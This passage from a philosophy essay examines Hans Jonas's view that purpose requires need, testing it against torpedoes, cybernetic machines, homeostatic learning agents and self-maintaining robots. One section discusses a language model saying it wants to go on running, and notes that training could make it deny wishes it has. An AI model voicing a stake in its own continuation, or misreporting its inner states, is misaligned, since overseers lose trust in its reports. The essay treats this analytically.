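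It is more promising to drop the requirement that an organism's activity be continuous. A dried tardigrade is a product of its own earlier metabolism, which made the substances that protect its cells while they are dry. It is also slowly deteriorating, because its DNA collects damage that it cannot repair until it has water again. If it stays dry for too long, it will never revive. An abandoned car deteriorates too, but it did not build itself and will not repair itself when somebody fills the tank. On this version, an organism's activity may stop for a time, but the organism exists only because of what it has already done and will last only if it becomes active again.

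A bacterial spore also fits this version, and it raises the question of whether a thing can have purposes while it is not running. The spore has receptors in its inner membrane for nutrients such as certain amino acids, and it germinates when enough of them reach it. It waits for food in roughly the sense that a torpedo with its microphones switched on waits for a ship. Either the spore has a purpose while it waits, or its purposes lapse when it goes dormant and return when it wakes. The second view seems more natural, since we wouldn't say that a dried tardigrade is trying to do anything.

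But dropping "continuous" weakens step 7. Being able to rest no longer disqualifies a machine, so the remaining objection to the torpedo is that it neither made itself nor repairs itself, and engineers could in principle build machines that make and repair themselves.

### Salmon, octopuses and the pilot

If an animal's purposes all come from concern about its own continued existence, the way some animals reproduce is hard to explain. Sockeye salmon stop feeding when they leave the sea to breed. Some then swim more than a thousand kilometres upstream on stored fat, spawn, and die within weeks. The female of a deep-sea octopus guards her eggs until they hatch and dies soon afterwards. Researchers in California watched one guard her eggs for four and a half years and never saw her eat.

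Jonas included love among the emotions that create goals, so he was not thinking only of food and danger. But his account of reproduction is thin. Farrell (2010) defends Jonas in the dissertation *Deriving “Ought” from “Is”*, but considers the lack of an account of sexual reproduction a gap in Jonas's theory, and says that living creatures have the purpose of preserving their species as well as themselves.

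Including the survival of the species accounts for the salmon, but it fits badly with Jonas's criticism of the picture of evolution in which the germ line goes on and uses one body after another as a disposable means. If the salmon's purpose in the river is to continue its species, the salmon begins to look like such a means, and if the purpose is the salmon's own, that purpose is not survival.

The same difficulty is clearer in human beings. The pilot in Jonas's torpedo can climb out, but he could also decide to stay in. From November 1944 the Japanese navy sent men out in a piloted torpedo, the Kaiten, and did not expect them to return. Such a pilot clearly has a purpose, and achieving it destroys the existence that, on Jonas's account, his concern is about.

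In the 1991 lecture, Jonas stressed that even people in the worst misery rarely choose suicide. This is evidence of a strong general tendency to hold on to life, but it does not support a claim about all purposes, since a single pilot who means to die is enough to refute such a claim.

Biologists say that natural selection favoured perception and emotion because they helped animals survive. Elsewhere in the lecture, Jonas asks what survives, and answers that these means of survival have become part of the end. An animal that perceives wants to go on as a perceiving animal, and a very sick person who wants to live wants to think and feel, not just digest. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux similarly argue that, throughout his philosophy, Jonas never took self-preservation to mean staying unchanged, and that in his ethics he distinguishes the bare existence of human beings from the condition that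 makes them truly human.

It stretches "self-preservation" too far to say that the pilot preserves what he is by dying as a loyal man rather than living as a deserter. If a pilot who bails out and a pilot who stays in are both preserving themselves, we can no longer use the term to predict what either will do.

Jonas would do better to distinguish the origin of purposes from their aims. Creatures with something to lose were the first to care about anything, but once creatures can care, they can care about a clutch of eggs or about comrades on another ship. The salmon and the pilot are still creatures of need, and the pilot's heart is probably pounding as he steers. On this reading, Jonas's thesis is about which things can have purposes, and it doesn't imply that every purpose serves its owner's survival. He would have to withdraw the claim that all of an organism's goals derive from concern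 for its own continuation.

### Whether purpose requires need

Jonas holds that need is both sufficient and necessary for purpose. He puts this most clearly in *The Phenomenon of Life*: "there is no organism without teleology; there is no teleology without inwardness" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo). The first clause means that every organism, even the simplest, has purposes. Since Jonas also thinks that a needful way of existing is what makes something an organism, he is committed to the view that need is sufficient for purpose. The second clause makes inwardness necessary for purpose, and he finds inwardness only in living things. In the 1953 essay he says outright that only living things have needs, and he says that emotions rooted in need are what make behaviour purposive.

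Jonas has to claim that need is both sufficient and necessary for purpose. He credits amoebas with purposes on the ground that need is sufficient, because he has no other evidence that they have any. But this doesn't show that torpedoes lack purposes, just as a fever is sufficient for being ill but plenty of ill people have no fever. To conclude that a machine has no purposes because it has no needs, he must also claim that need is necessary, which is step 8 of the argument.

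A candle flame needs wax but has no concern, so need is not sufficient for concern, at least if need means only depending on a supply that one's own activity uses up. The claim that need is sufficient becomes plausible if Jonas adds that the organism must also regulate itself when the supply is threatened, at least for a kind of concern that does not include feeling.

The other claim is harder to test, because everything we agree has purposes is also alive. The only counterexamples are imaginary. Jonas began the 1991 lecture with the Homeric habit of calling human beings "mortals" to distinguish them from the immortal gods. Those gods have purposes. They take sides at Troy and plot against one another, and Zeus grieves over his son Sarpedon, whom he decides not to save.

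Jonas would answer that these gods are human beings whom a poet has imagined as immortal. In the lecture he said that one clings only to what can be taken away, and that mortality may be the narrow gate through which value entered an otherwise indifferent universe. He called this speculation and presented it as a question.

Zeus cannot die, but he can lose his son Sarpedon, which suggests that mortality may not be necessary for purpose. If that is coherent, having a stake requires being able to lose something, and one's own existence is only the most common example. An opponent could accept that a thing that can lose nothing has no purposes, and still deny that having purposes requires being able to die. Jonas's reason for thinking otherwise is mainly historical. As far as we know, caring began with creatures that had to keep themselves alive. This is a good reason to expect that something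 that never had to do so will not care about anything, but it doesn't prove that it couldn't.

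## How Jonas claims to know that organisms have purposes

A biologist can show from outside that a bacterium will die without sugar, but her measurements don't show that the bacterium is concerned about it. Jonas thought we can conclude that it is concerned because each of us knows from our own case what it is to have a purpose. In the 1953 essay he uses this knowledge against theorists of cybernetics, and in "Is God a Mathematician?" he uses it against the idea that physics could describe life completely.

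### The theorist who leaves himself out

Jonas complains that cyberneticians explain everyone's behaviour except their own by feedback. If we ask a cybernetician why he accepts cybernetics, he will say that he thinks the theory is true and is interested in truth, or perhaps that he expects it to do some good, without mentioning signals or error correction.

Jonas's example is Northrop, who wanted to explain how ideas, such as those of a political ideology, can change what people do. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had described loops of nerve cells in which impulses could keep circulating after the stimulus had gone. Northrop thought that such loops could hold ideas, which guide behaviour by acting on the nerves that move the muscles. Jonas applied this theory to Northrop. If it is right, the theory is one more set of impulses circulating in Northrop's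 head, and those impulses moved his hand when he wrote it down. Yet Northrop offered it to his readers as true and expected them to judge it on the evidence.

This is a difficulty only if a belief cannot have both a physical cause and a reason. Suppose a girl adds 17 and 25 and writes 42. Her nerve cells made her hand move, and she also wrote 42 because that is the sum. The explanations do not compete, because her nerve cells would have produced a different answer if the numbers had been different. They would compete if a hypnotist had made her write 42 in answer to every question, because the sum would then have made no difference.

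Northrop's circuits need not work like the hypnotist. If the impulses in his head would have been different with different evidence, he can have accepted his theory because of both the impulses and the evidence. Feedback could even be part of the explanation. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse for 10:14, sees it begin at 10:16 and revises her calculation, she uses an error to correct her beliefs. Jonas's service in the war may help to explain why he wrote so much about mortality, but that is no reason to ignore his arguments.

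Jonas could reply that correcting errors doesn't require an interest in truth, since a program can revise its predictions without caring whether they are right. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on what caring is, which Jonas explains through his account of need and concern. That cyberneticians leave themselves out of their own theory adds no support to that account.

This inconsistency also does not show that cybernetics is false. If a doctor warns his patients about smoking but smokes as if his own lungs were safe, he is inconsistent, but his warning is still true. Jonas would need to show that a theory of feedback *cannot* explain why someone accepts it. That would refute the claim that the theory explains all human behaviour, but not its account of governors and tremors. He shows only that Northrop had not given such an explanation, which makes the theory incomplete. Some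 later cyberneticians saw this as work still to be done. Heinz von Foerster points out in *Ethics and Second-order Cybernetics* that a brain has to write any theory of the brain, so a complete theory must also explain how it came to be written.

Hverven and Netland reconstruct a stronger version of the argument from Jonas's later work. Someone who argues that purposes do not exist has the purpose of convincing people, so making the argument contradicts its conclusion. The opponent can insist that our experience of having purposes is an illusion, but then he has to accept that he was not really trying to tell anyone anything.

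This is a good argument against people who deny that purposes exist, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not deny that. They could describe their own attempt to persuade readers as purposeful, since persuasion can also involve correcting errors, as when a lecturer sees puzzled faces and explains the point again. They contradict themselves only if "purpose" means more than feedback, which is what Jonas has to prove. The argument also covers only human beings, since foxes and torpedoes do not argue about whether purposes exist.

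### What the mathematician misses

"Is God a Mathematician?" begins with the astronomer James Jeans's remark that the architect of the universe appears to be a pure mathematician. Jonas asks what such a being would see if it knew only the position and movement of everything in the world. When a fox eats a hare, this observer could follow every atom from the hare into the fox and then out again. It would never see the laws of physics fail, so it would not need to mention the fox to explain what happened. The fox's unity and its sameness over time would look like a convenient fiction, like a cloud's outline to someone who knows where every droplet is.

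Jonas concludes that the observer would miss life altogether. We recognize it, he argues, because we are living bodies and know from the inside what it is to be one thing that keeps itself going. He sums this up as "life can be known only by life".

Jonas's bodiless mathematician might miss less than Jonas thought. It could find the regions where a pattern persists while the atoms in it change, then separate foxes from candle flames by looking for closure, which can be detected without a body. Given enough time, it could list all the organisms on Earth.

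Jonas's argument is stronger when it concerns experience. He argues that the mathematician would know everything about light, eyes and nerves, but would not know about seeing. Philosophers still argue over whether a physical description must leave this out. Even if it must, each of us knows about seeing only from our own case. None of us has been a bacterium, so we can't tell from experience, any more than the mathematician can, whether a bacterium is concerned about anything.

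Jonas says that we constantly infer from our own case to other organisms, adding an inner identity to the outward evidence of metabolism. The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected in 2010 that nothing in the outward evidence justifies this addition. He argued that if metabolism is only chemistry, Jonas is projecting his own inner life onto it.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward (2016) criticize Jonas's influence on enactivism on similar grounds. Several enactivists had adopted his view that every living thing has some early form of concern and desire. Villalobos and Ward use the term "Jonasian inference" for inferring features of all organisms' experience from features of human experience. They argue that this inference is anthropomorphic and breaks a basic rule of scientific inquiry, which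 forbids unexplained purposes in nature. Enactivists can therefore either give up the inference or defend a conception of science that allows it. Villalobos and Ward recommend turning instead to the biologist Humberto Maturana, whose original theory describes living things as systems that produce themselves and does not attribute purposes to them.

"Anthropomorphism" can mean crediting something with human features it lacks, which is always a mistake, or describing it in concepts we first learned from human life, which may be unavoidable. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, one of the replies the journal printed with the article, argues that the charge of anthropomorphism depends on an ambiguity in the word and leaves Villalobos and Ward's own position open to the same charge. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* defends a "modern" anthropomorphism as compatible with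 today's life sciences. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* answers that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. According to Sachs, Villalobos and Ward replied that they object only to purposes that receive no further explanation, and that enactivists might one day provide one.

Hverven and Netland defend Jonas by setting out five of his arguments. One is that people who deny that purposes exist contradict themselves.

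Another argument concerns the rule that Villalobos and Ward rely on. Jonas argued that science has never discovered that nature lacks purposes. Early modern scientists decided to look only for the causes that push events along, so their investigations could not have shown that purposes are absent. A critic can answer that the method has succeeded so well that purposes are probably not needed. Jonas would then return to our own case, since at least human beings have purposes. His argument removes an obstacle to his view but gives no evidence that foxes or bacteria have purposes too.

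Jonas also appeals to evolution. If human beings have purposes and descend from other animals, it would be strange for purpose to have appeared all at once in our species. A fox stalking a hare seems to have a purpose even though it cannot talk, which counts against the view of some philosophers that purpose came with language. Hverven and Netland conclude that evolution shifts the burden of proof onto those who treat human beings as an exception. That seems right for foxes, but Jonas also attributes purpose to single cells, and common descent doesn't support that. A trait can evolve gradually from something else, as bones did, without being present to a small degree in bacteria.

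The argument from metabolism still does not show that need involves concern, as the candle flame made clear. Hverven and Netland agree that metabolism alone, taken as a chemical process, does not show that anything is alive in Jonas's sense. They treat it as pointing to the kind of body we already recognise as alive when we meet it.

Their defence therefore depends most on the last argument, which is about meeting other living things. In *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript that publishers rejected and that appeared only in 2016, Jonas asks how we find out whether something is alive. We check whether an accident victim is breathing, tickle a motionless lizard with a stalk of grass to see whether it moves, and watch a newly planted sapling for some days to see whether it grows. In "Change and Permanence", a 1969 essay, he denies that we know our own minds first and then project what we find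 onto others. A child learns what anger is by living among people who get angry, and could not have worked it out alone. He thought animals recognise life too, since an animal can see aggression in the eyes or posture of another species.

This answers Barbaras's version of the charge. If we see the lizard as alive from the start, we do not begin with a moving piece of chemistry and add an inner life to it. However, Hverven and Netland admit that the texts do not all support this reading. A few pages after discussing the lizard, Jonas writes that we observe only its movements and know about sensation and excitement from ourselves.

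The recognition can also be mistaken. People often take a chimpanzee's wide grin for a smile, although it is usually a sign of fear or submission. Hverven and Netland think that a closer look will usually correct such errors. This works for a chimpanzee, because we can watch what frightens it and what it does next, but it works less well for a bacterium. We can see a bacterium swim towards sugar, but it has no face or posture, and someone who doubts that it is concerned about anything could watch it for years without changing their mind.

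Hverven and Netland concede a further difficulty. Jonas credits living things with purpose and inner life in proportion to how closely they resemble us. In one passage he suggests that human beings may be the measure of all things, because we are the most complete kind of being we know. We may then have to understand other living things by subtraction, taking something away from a human being to get an animal and more to get a plant. Hverven and Netland object that this makes an eagle's flight only a form of locomotion, like our walking, and leaves out a freedom that the eagle has and we lack.

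### Sachs's division

Sachs thinks that Jonas made two claims, and that we can accept one without the other. The first is that cybernetics failed to explain the purposes of organisms, because the feedback in a torpedo passes signals round a fixed structure and does nothing to produce that structure. Sachs accepts this. The second is that science cannot explain purpose at all, so our knowledge of it has to rest on our experience of being alive. Sachs rejects this because he thinks closure can explain purpose. The causes in an organism run in a circle, as the cyberneticians thought, but they also produce the conditions for their own continuation.

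If Sachs is right, enactivists who want to do cognitive science do not need Jonas's appeal to experience and should avoid it. He leaves open whether they may use it in a philosophy of nature, which tries to fit the results of the sciences into one intelligible picture and does not guide experiments. *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology* draws a similar line. Biologists may ask whether treating organisms as goal-directed improves their explanations, while philosophers ask how such a view would change our conception of nature and of ourselves. Ward, who had accused Jonas's followers of mixing enactivism's scientific project with its more visionary one, agrees in *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism* (2023) that enactivists should separate the two, but wonders whether they may sometimes need to merge.

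Sachs allows in a footnote that the organisational approach may describe only the kind of causation on which purpose rests, without explaining how purpose arose from things that had none. He also has not shown that an appeal to experience is unnecessary if Jonas meant that the organism feels something.

### What the method can find in a machine

Jonas's claim that "life can be known only by life" is about who can recognise purposes. Even if he was right that we recognise purpose because we are alive, it would not follow that machines have none. Similarly, perhaps only a creature that feels pain can know what pain is, but we could not infer from this whether crabs feel pain.

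Jonas's example of the mathematician weakens his argument further. According to Jonas, a mathematician who analysed only the physical record would never discover the inner side of a fox. We are in the same situation when we look at a torpedo's wiring diagram and find no concern there, and we would find none in a diagram of the fox's nerves either. So Jonas cannot treat the absence of concern from the physical record as evidence against the torpedo unless he also treats it as evidence against the fox.

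Jonas can say that we have reasons to credit the fox with concern, because it is related to us, has a body like ours and struggles when caught. We have no such reasons for the torpedo, and it is sensible not to attribute a purpose to something without a reason. This supports the conclusion that we have no grounds for thinking torpedoes have purposes of their own. It supports Jonas's stronger claim that they have none only if his method would detect a machine's purpose if there were one. If someone searches a beach with a metal detector and hears nothing, there are probably no coins there, but there could still be plastic.

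Encounters do not help much either. A robot dog that whimpers and pulls away when a child steps on its foot would pass the test that Jonas used on the lizard. Hverven and Netland would expect us to discover the mistake on a closer look, and we would find a battery and motors. That shows that the dog is not alive. To conclude that it has no concern, we have to assume that only living things have any, which is what the encounter was supposed to help us decide. A program in a data centre gives us even less to go on, because it has no body to touch or watch. If Jonas's scale has trouble with an eagle, it has no place for a purpose in something that shares neither our ancestry nor our kind of body, and to that extent the method excludes machines before anyone has examined them.

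Closure is a fairer test because it relies on evidence. An engineer can check whether a machine makes the parts that keep it working without needing to feel any kinship with it. A homing torpedo fails this test, and so does the CoinRun agent, which did nothing to produce or maintain the computer it ran on. A machine of a different design could in principle pass.

Biologists arrived at closure by studying things they already recognised as alive, so someone might object that likeness to ourselves still decides what has purposes. But people first identified gold by its colour and weight, and by studying those samples chemists learned to detect gold in ore that looks like ordinary rock. Similarly, our experience of living things could tell us where to start looking for purposes without settling which things have them. Defenders of Jonas can accept this, though they would have to give up the idea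 that a living observer's recognition is decisive.

### A language model's statements about its wishes

Unlike a torpedo, a language model can produce the sentence "I want to go on running". We normally take a person's word about their own wishes, and Jonas placed great weight on how living things express themselves, so such a sentence may look like the evidence of purpose that other machines lack.

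But the model would be likely to produce such sentences whether or not it had any wishes. Developers first train it to predict text, much of which comes from people who wanted things and wrote about wanting them. A model that does this well can continue a diary entry about fear of death as easily as a recipe. Developers then train it to answer questions, including questions about itself, and a user can change its answers by asking it to play a different character. Its denials are no better as evidence, because if developers have rewarded it for saying that it has no wishes, it will say so even if it has some.

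A child's words are better evidence than a language model's because they are connected to other things we can observe. Before she could speak, she cried when she had not eaten and stopped when someone fed her. Her parents taught her the word "hungry" when they could see that she was hungry, so the word became attached to a state she was already in. This fits Jonas's view in "Change and Permanence" that we learn to know our own minds by living with other people. A language model learns how people use "want" from other words. The people who later rate its answers can tell whether an answer sounds right, but they cannot check it against a wish, as the parents could check "hungry" against whether the child had eaten.

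A model's statement would count for more if researchers could trace it to an internal state that also guided the model's actions in situations where copying human text would lead it to act differently. They would then be relying on the model's behaviour and internal workings. They would still have to ask whether the state was a wish in Jonas's sense or a setting like a thermostat's.

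## Machines built to keep themselves going

If a thing must have needs before it can have purposes, as Jonas held, an engineer might give a machine purposes by building one with needs. Engineers were already making machines that looked after themselves to some degree when Jonas wrote his essay, and a few later researchers have tried it with his argument in mind. Three questions help to decide whether any of them succeeded:

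- Does failure end the system, or does it only change a number? A fox that stops finding food dies, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin only missed 10 points.
- Does its activity rebuild the parts that act? A fox turns hares into the muscles it hunts with, while petrol never becomes part of an engine.
- Does its own organisation set the limits it has to keep within, or does an engineer? A fox dies if its body temperature falls too far, whatever anyone decides, but a householder can turn a thermostat from 20 degrees down to 15.

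The question about limits is what keeps them in place now, not who first created them. Farmers bred the laying hen, but they cannot adjust a particular hen so that it no longer needs food. An engineer can usually change a machine's limit without damaging the machine.

A machine does not acquire a need just because failure destroys it. If an engineer wires a thermostat to an explosive that goes off when the room falls below 15 degrees, failure destroys the thermostat, but warmth does nothing to sustain it. If the engineer removes the explosive, the supposed need disappears and the same thermostat remains, whereas a fox could not lose its need for food and remain the same fox.

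### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a nervous system can work mechanically and still produce behaviour that improves with experience. He pointed out that activity alone does not help a machine survive, since a car with a full tank, set moving without a driver, will probably destroy itself sooner than one left standing. Jonas would have agreed that a machine can safely stay idle, but Ashby wanted to know how an active one could preserve itself.

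Ashby began by defining survival. If someone cuts a man's hair from four inches to one, little happens, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 30, he soon dies. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure, which are closely tied to survival and to one another, "essential variables." An animal survives as long as all of them stay within certain limits. To find out which quantities are essential, a biologist can disturb each one and see whether it drifts back or moves further away until the animal has turned into something very different.

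In the late 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine for keeping four quantities within limits. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet and sent out a current proportional to how far the magnet had swung from the centre. That current pushed the magnets in the other three units. Whether the magnets settled or swung away depended on the strength and direction of the connections. A 25-position rotary switch in each unit set these, giving 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to another position. The switch kept changing position until the magnet came back.

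In one test, Ashby used a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection, so that the feedback increased each error. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the machine went through three settings that failed and stopped at the fourth. He also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat reached settings that kept the joined magnets steady. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable because the new settings depended on it.

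An ordinary automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards would roll the aircraft further and further. Ashby wrote that a homeostat in its place would do the same until the roll triggered a change of settings, and would then search for settings that levelled the aircraft. So the homeostat, unlike Sperry's frogs, adapts when its actions have the opposite of their usual effect.

When one of the homeostat's magnets passed 45 degrees, the only effect was that a switch turned. Ashby chose where the relay closed, and could have moved the limit to 30 degrees without harming the machine. By his own method of finding essential variables, the magnet's angle is not one of them, only a stand-in for one. The homeostat would have stopped working without its power supply or the water in the troughs that picked up each magnet's position, but it had no means of maintaining either.

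### The tortoise and its hutch

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built a machine that did look after its power supply. By December 1949 he was showing the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had two valves, a contact that registered bumps, and a light-sensitive cell that turned with the steering wheel. Walter wanted his model to resemble an animal "Not in looks, but in action", according to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*. The 1943 paper had similarly compared animals with machines by what they do.

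A tortoise with a full battery approached moderate light but turned away from strong light, so it kept out of its brightly lit hutch. As the battery ran down, strong light began to attract it, and it drove into the hutch. Asaro describes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* how it recharged there through contacts in its wheels and then went wandering again. The tortoise had no separate plan for recharging; the state of the battery changed how it responded to light.

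The machines were less reliable than the publicity suggested. Holland examined the one surviving film of Elmer and Elsie and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering to make it run straight home. Better evidence that Elsie could return to its hutch comes from a long-exposure photograph that Walter published, in which a candle on its back traces its path there.

Even a robot tortoise that always returned to its charger did not need to, because a flat battery did it no harm. Its owner could leave it uncharged for years, and the same is true of a robot vacuum cleaner that misses its dock. Elmer and Elsie were apparently dismantled in 1951, while two later tortoises, built that year, survive in museums.

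This makes it hard to say how much a machine's survival depends on what it does. *Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes to measure agency by that dependence. A system has high agency if staying viable over some period depends heavily on its acting appropriately, and low agency if its actions make little difference. If "viable" means having a charged battery, the tortoise has high agency, because it must reach the hutch again and again. If it means continuing to exist, the tortoise has almost none. *Cognition spaces* classes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as an instrument of human agency rather than a viable agent in its own right. That seems right, but a Roomba also returns to its dock to recharge, so the classification depends on not counting a charged battery as survival.

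### Di Paolo's robots

In his review of Jonas, Di Paolo wrote that the purposes of a goal-seeking machine are derived and "do not feed back into its constitution". Whether a torpedo hits or misses makes no difference to how its steering gear works. He suggested that robotics might do better if a controller's own organisation depended on what the robot did.

He had tried something similar in 2000 with a simulated robot that steered towards lights. A small network of artificial neurons controlled it, and each neuron had a normal range of activity. A neuron's connections stayed fixed while it was in its range. When it left the range, they changed until its activity returned to normal. Di Paolo (2006) explains in lecture slides that the activity of the individual neurons served as the essential variables, in place of Ashby's magnets. He designed the networks by simulated evolution, selecting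 robots that both reached lights and kept their neurons within range.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, and the robot turned away from every light. Its neurons left their normal ranges and its connections started to change. After driving the wrong way for a long time, robots of this kind could recover and approach lights again, although he had never selected them for coping with swapped sensors.

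Failing to reach lights disturbed the network that steered the robot, and so affected the controller's organisation. But lights were linked to stable neurons only because Di Paolo had selected for both. He could have selected robots whose neurons were stable in the dark, and they would have "needed" darkness just as much. The neurons would also have continued to exist in the running computer however far their activity went out of range.

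In 2003 Di Paolo suggested that habits might be a better model. A habit exists only because someone keeps practising it, and practising it makes them more likely to do it again. A man's habit of walking to the same café every morning fades if he stays at home for a few months. Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran modelled this in 2014 with a simulated robot that tended to repeat the movements it had made after similar sensor readings. Patterns of movement grew stronger when the robot repeated them and faded when it did not.

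This answers the question about limits better than any of the earlier machines did. Nobody tells the robot which patterns to keep, and a pattern persists only if the robot's own activity keeps reproducing it. But when a pattern fails, only the habit ends, and the robot is still there to form another. In his review, Di Paolo left open whether a system that does not metabolise could have purposes of its own. A habit is the best candidate so far, but it is less clear that the robot has a stake in keeping it, since people are often glad to lose their habits.

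### Reward as relief

Jonas thought cybernetics had left out appetite. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave appetite a precise form. They proposed that an animal is rewarded, in the reinforcement learning sense, when its internal state moves closer to what its body requires. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of their framework, presents it as an account of how organisms learn to keep themselves stable and as a possible basis for autonomous robots.

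The theory starts from a set point, such as a normal level of energy. The distance from the set point is the drive, D. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = β × (D before − D after),

where β only sets the scale. Suppose that the set point is 100 and β is 1. At an energy of 60, the drive is 40. Twenty units of food bring the energy to 80 and the drive to 20, so the food is worth 20. At an energy of 90, the same food brings the energy to 110. The drive was 10 and is still 10, so the food is worth nothing. At 100 it is worth −20.

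An agent cannot gain under this rule by starving itself to collect a reward for eating. If its energy falls from 100 to 60, it loses 40 in reward, and a meal that takes it back to 100 only makes up the loss. Over a whole run, the drives in between cancel out, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. If later rewards count for less, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, starving leaves the agent worse off. With a discount of 0.9, a meal one step after the fast is worth 36, so the agent ends up 4 behind. More generally, maximising the discounted reward is then equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of all future drives.

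Keramati and Gutkin used this to explain why animals sometimes move away from a set point on purpose. Rats that have learned to expect an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, raise their temperature beforehand. This makes them slightly too warm for a while but keeps them from becoming much too cold.

Someone still has to decide which deviations count. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes agents that minimise any deviation from those that minimise only a shortfall. If the target energy is 100, an agent of the first kind with an energy of 110 gains 10 by running in circles until it is back at 100. A well-fed animal does not usually exercise itself to the edge of hunger. An agent of the second kind gains nothing by running, and at an energy of 90 it gains 10 from eating 20 units of food. A fox's body determines which deviations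 matter. Being too hot is as dangerous as being too cold, while a little extra fat may get it through the winter. A programmer can pick either formula, and nothing happens to the program if the choice is wrong.

The programmer also chooses the set point and can change it from 100 to 200, or decide whether the run ends when the energy reaches 0 or lets it fall to −50. The computer does need electricity, but the agent's simulated meals don't affect the supply. So homeostatic reinforcement learning describes the pattern of appetite well, but it doesn't give the program a real need for food.

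### Making machines vulnerable

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build robots that can come to harm. They thought soft materials suited this because engineers can spread sensors throughout a soft body, so the robot could detect a tear or strain and protect itself. They hoped that a machine that had to maintain its own body might develop something like feelings.

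*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability more exactly. A system is vulnerable if a decline in its condition reduces its ability to correct the decline. A robot that uses one unit of charge a second and sets out for its charger with 50 units left can travel 50 metres if it always moves at 1 metre a second. If its speed instead falls in proportion to its charge, from 1 metre a second at 100 units, it starts at half a metre a second, averages a quarter of a metre a second, and stops after only 12.5 metres. A starving fox is vulnerable in the same way, because hunger weakens the legs it needs to catch its next hare.

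Vulnerability can also link one agent to another. The simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* had to maintain their own internal levels, and some could also observe a partner's condition. They learned to help only when the partner's decline also lowered their own level; observing it was not enough. This resembles the salmon and the octopus, whose purposes go beyond their own survival. But helping still maintained the agents' own levels, which the researchers had tied to the partner's, whereas the octopus gets nothing back for guarding her eggs.

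In *Need Is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a vulnerable neural network. The network classified pictures of digits or clothes, and its classifications raised or lowered its own learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. A mistake could therefore damage its ability to learn from later mistakes. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, the vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest.

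This shows that vulnerability can be useful, so engineers have good reason to be interested in it. In such a network, activity also changes the parts that act, because learning rewrites the weights. But the activity does not keep the weights in existence. If the researchers stop the program and come back in a year, they will find the same weights on the disk.

### Robots that eat

Some robots get their energy from food. Researchers in Bristol built robots powered by microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that an electrode collects as a current. Their EcoBot-II ran for days on eight dead flies, moving in short bursts because the cells produced so little power. EcoBot-III, which Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues described in 2010, could also take in food and water by itself and get rid of its waste.

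If EcoBot goes without food for long enough, its bacteria starve. But the need for food is the bacteria's, much as the purpose on board Jonas's piloted torpedo was the pilot's. A cow also relies on microbes to digest grass, but it builds its stomach, legs and everything else out of what they supply, whereas the flies fed to EcoBot never become part of its wheels.

In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described robots that add to their own bodies, a process they called robot metabolism. The robots consist of bars that can lengthen and shorten and that join together by magnets at their ends. One robot in the shape of a tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill. But the bars are made in a workshop, with motors and batteries already installed. The robots attach these finished parts to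 themselves, whereas a fox digests a hare and builds its own tissue from the nutrients.

Chemists have come closer with much simpler systems. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) discuss a 2025 experiment in which Katla and colleagues used light to make polymers that assemble themselves into tiny closed vesicles. The vesicles grow and give rise to new ones, although no part of them comes from a living thing. Unlike any of the robots, they are products of the chemical process that they help to carry on. But they barely regulate themselves, and López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count them as full agents.

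| System | What happens when it fails | Does it rebuild the parts that act? | What sets its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | A switch turns | No | The engineer |
| Walter's tortoise | It stops and can restart | No | The engineer |
| Di Paolo's light-seeking robot | Its connections change | It alters them but does not maintain the hardware | The engineer and simulated evolution |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learner | A number falls and the run may end | It alters its rule but does not maintain the hardware | The engineer |
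| EcoBot | It stops, and in time its bacteria die | Only the bacteria do | The bacteria's needs for food, the engineer for the rest |
| Polymer vesicles | They break up | Partly | Their own chemistry, in conditions that chemists supply |
| Bacterium | It dies | Yes | Its own organisation |

Di Paolo's condition for having a point of view requires a system to both produce and regulate itself. The self-regulating machines fail it because they do not produce themselves, and the vesicles that do produce themselves hardly regulate anything.

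Biologists also make xenobots from the cells of frog embryos. Xenobots swim, close their own wounds, and die when their cells run out of stored food. Every answer in the bacterium's row is true of their cells too. But xenobots show only that engineers can rearrange living things, which nobody disputed.

### Loops that keep themselves in existence

Sachs replies to cybernetics that circular causes can ground purpose if they sustain the system itself and do not just carry signals. This reply depends on the same difference between regulating and producing. Sachs writes that the circular causality of an organism "is not informational but constitutional".

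In the theory Sachs defends, closure connects an organism's constraints, the structures that channel its processes as an artery channels blood. Through these constraints the organism maintains some of the conditions it depends on, for instance by finding food and repairing its membranes, so the organism itself is the final cause of the whole activity.

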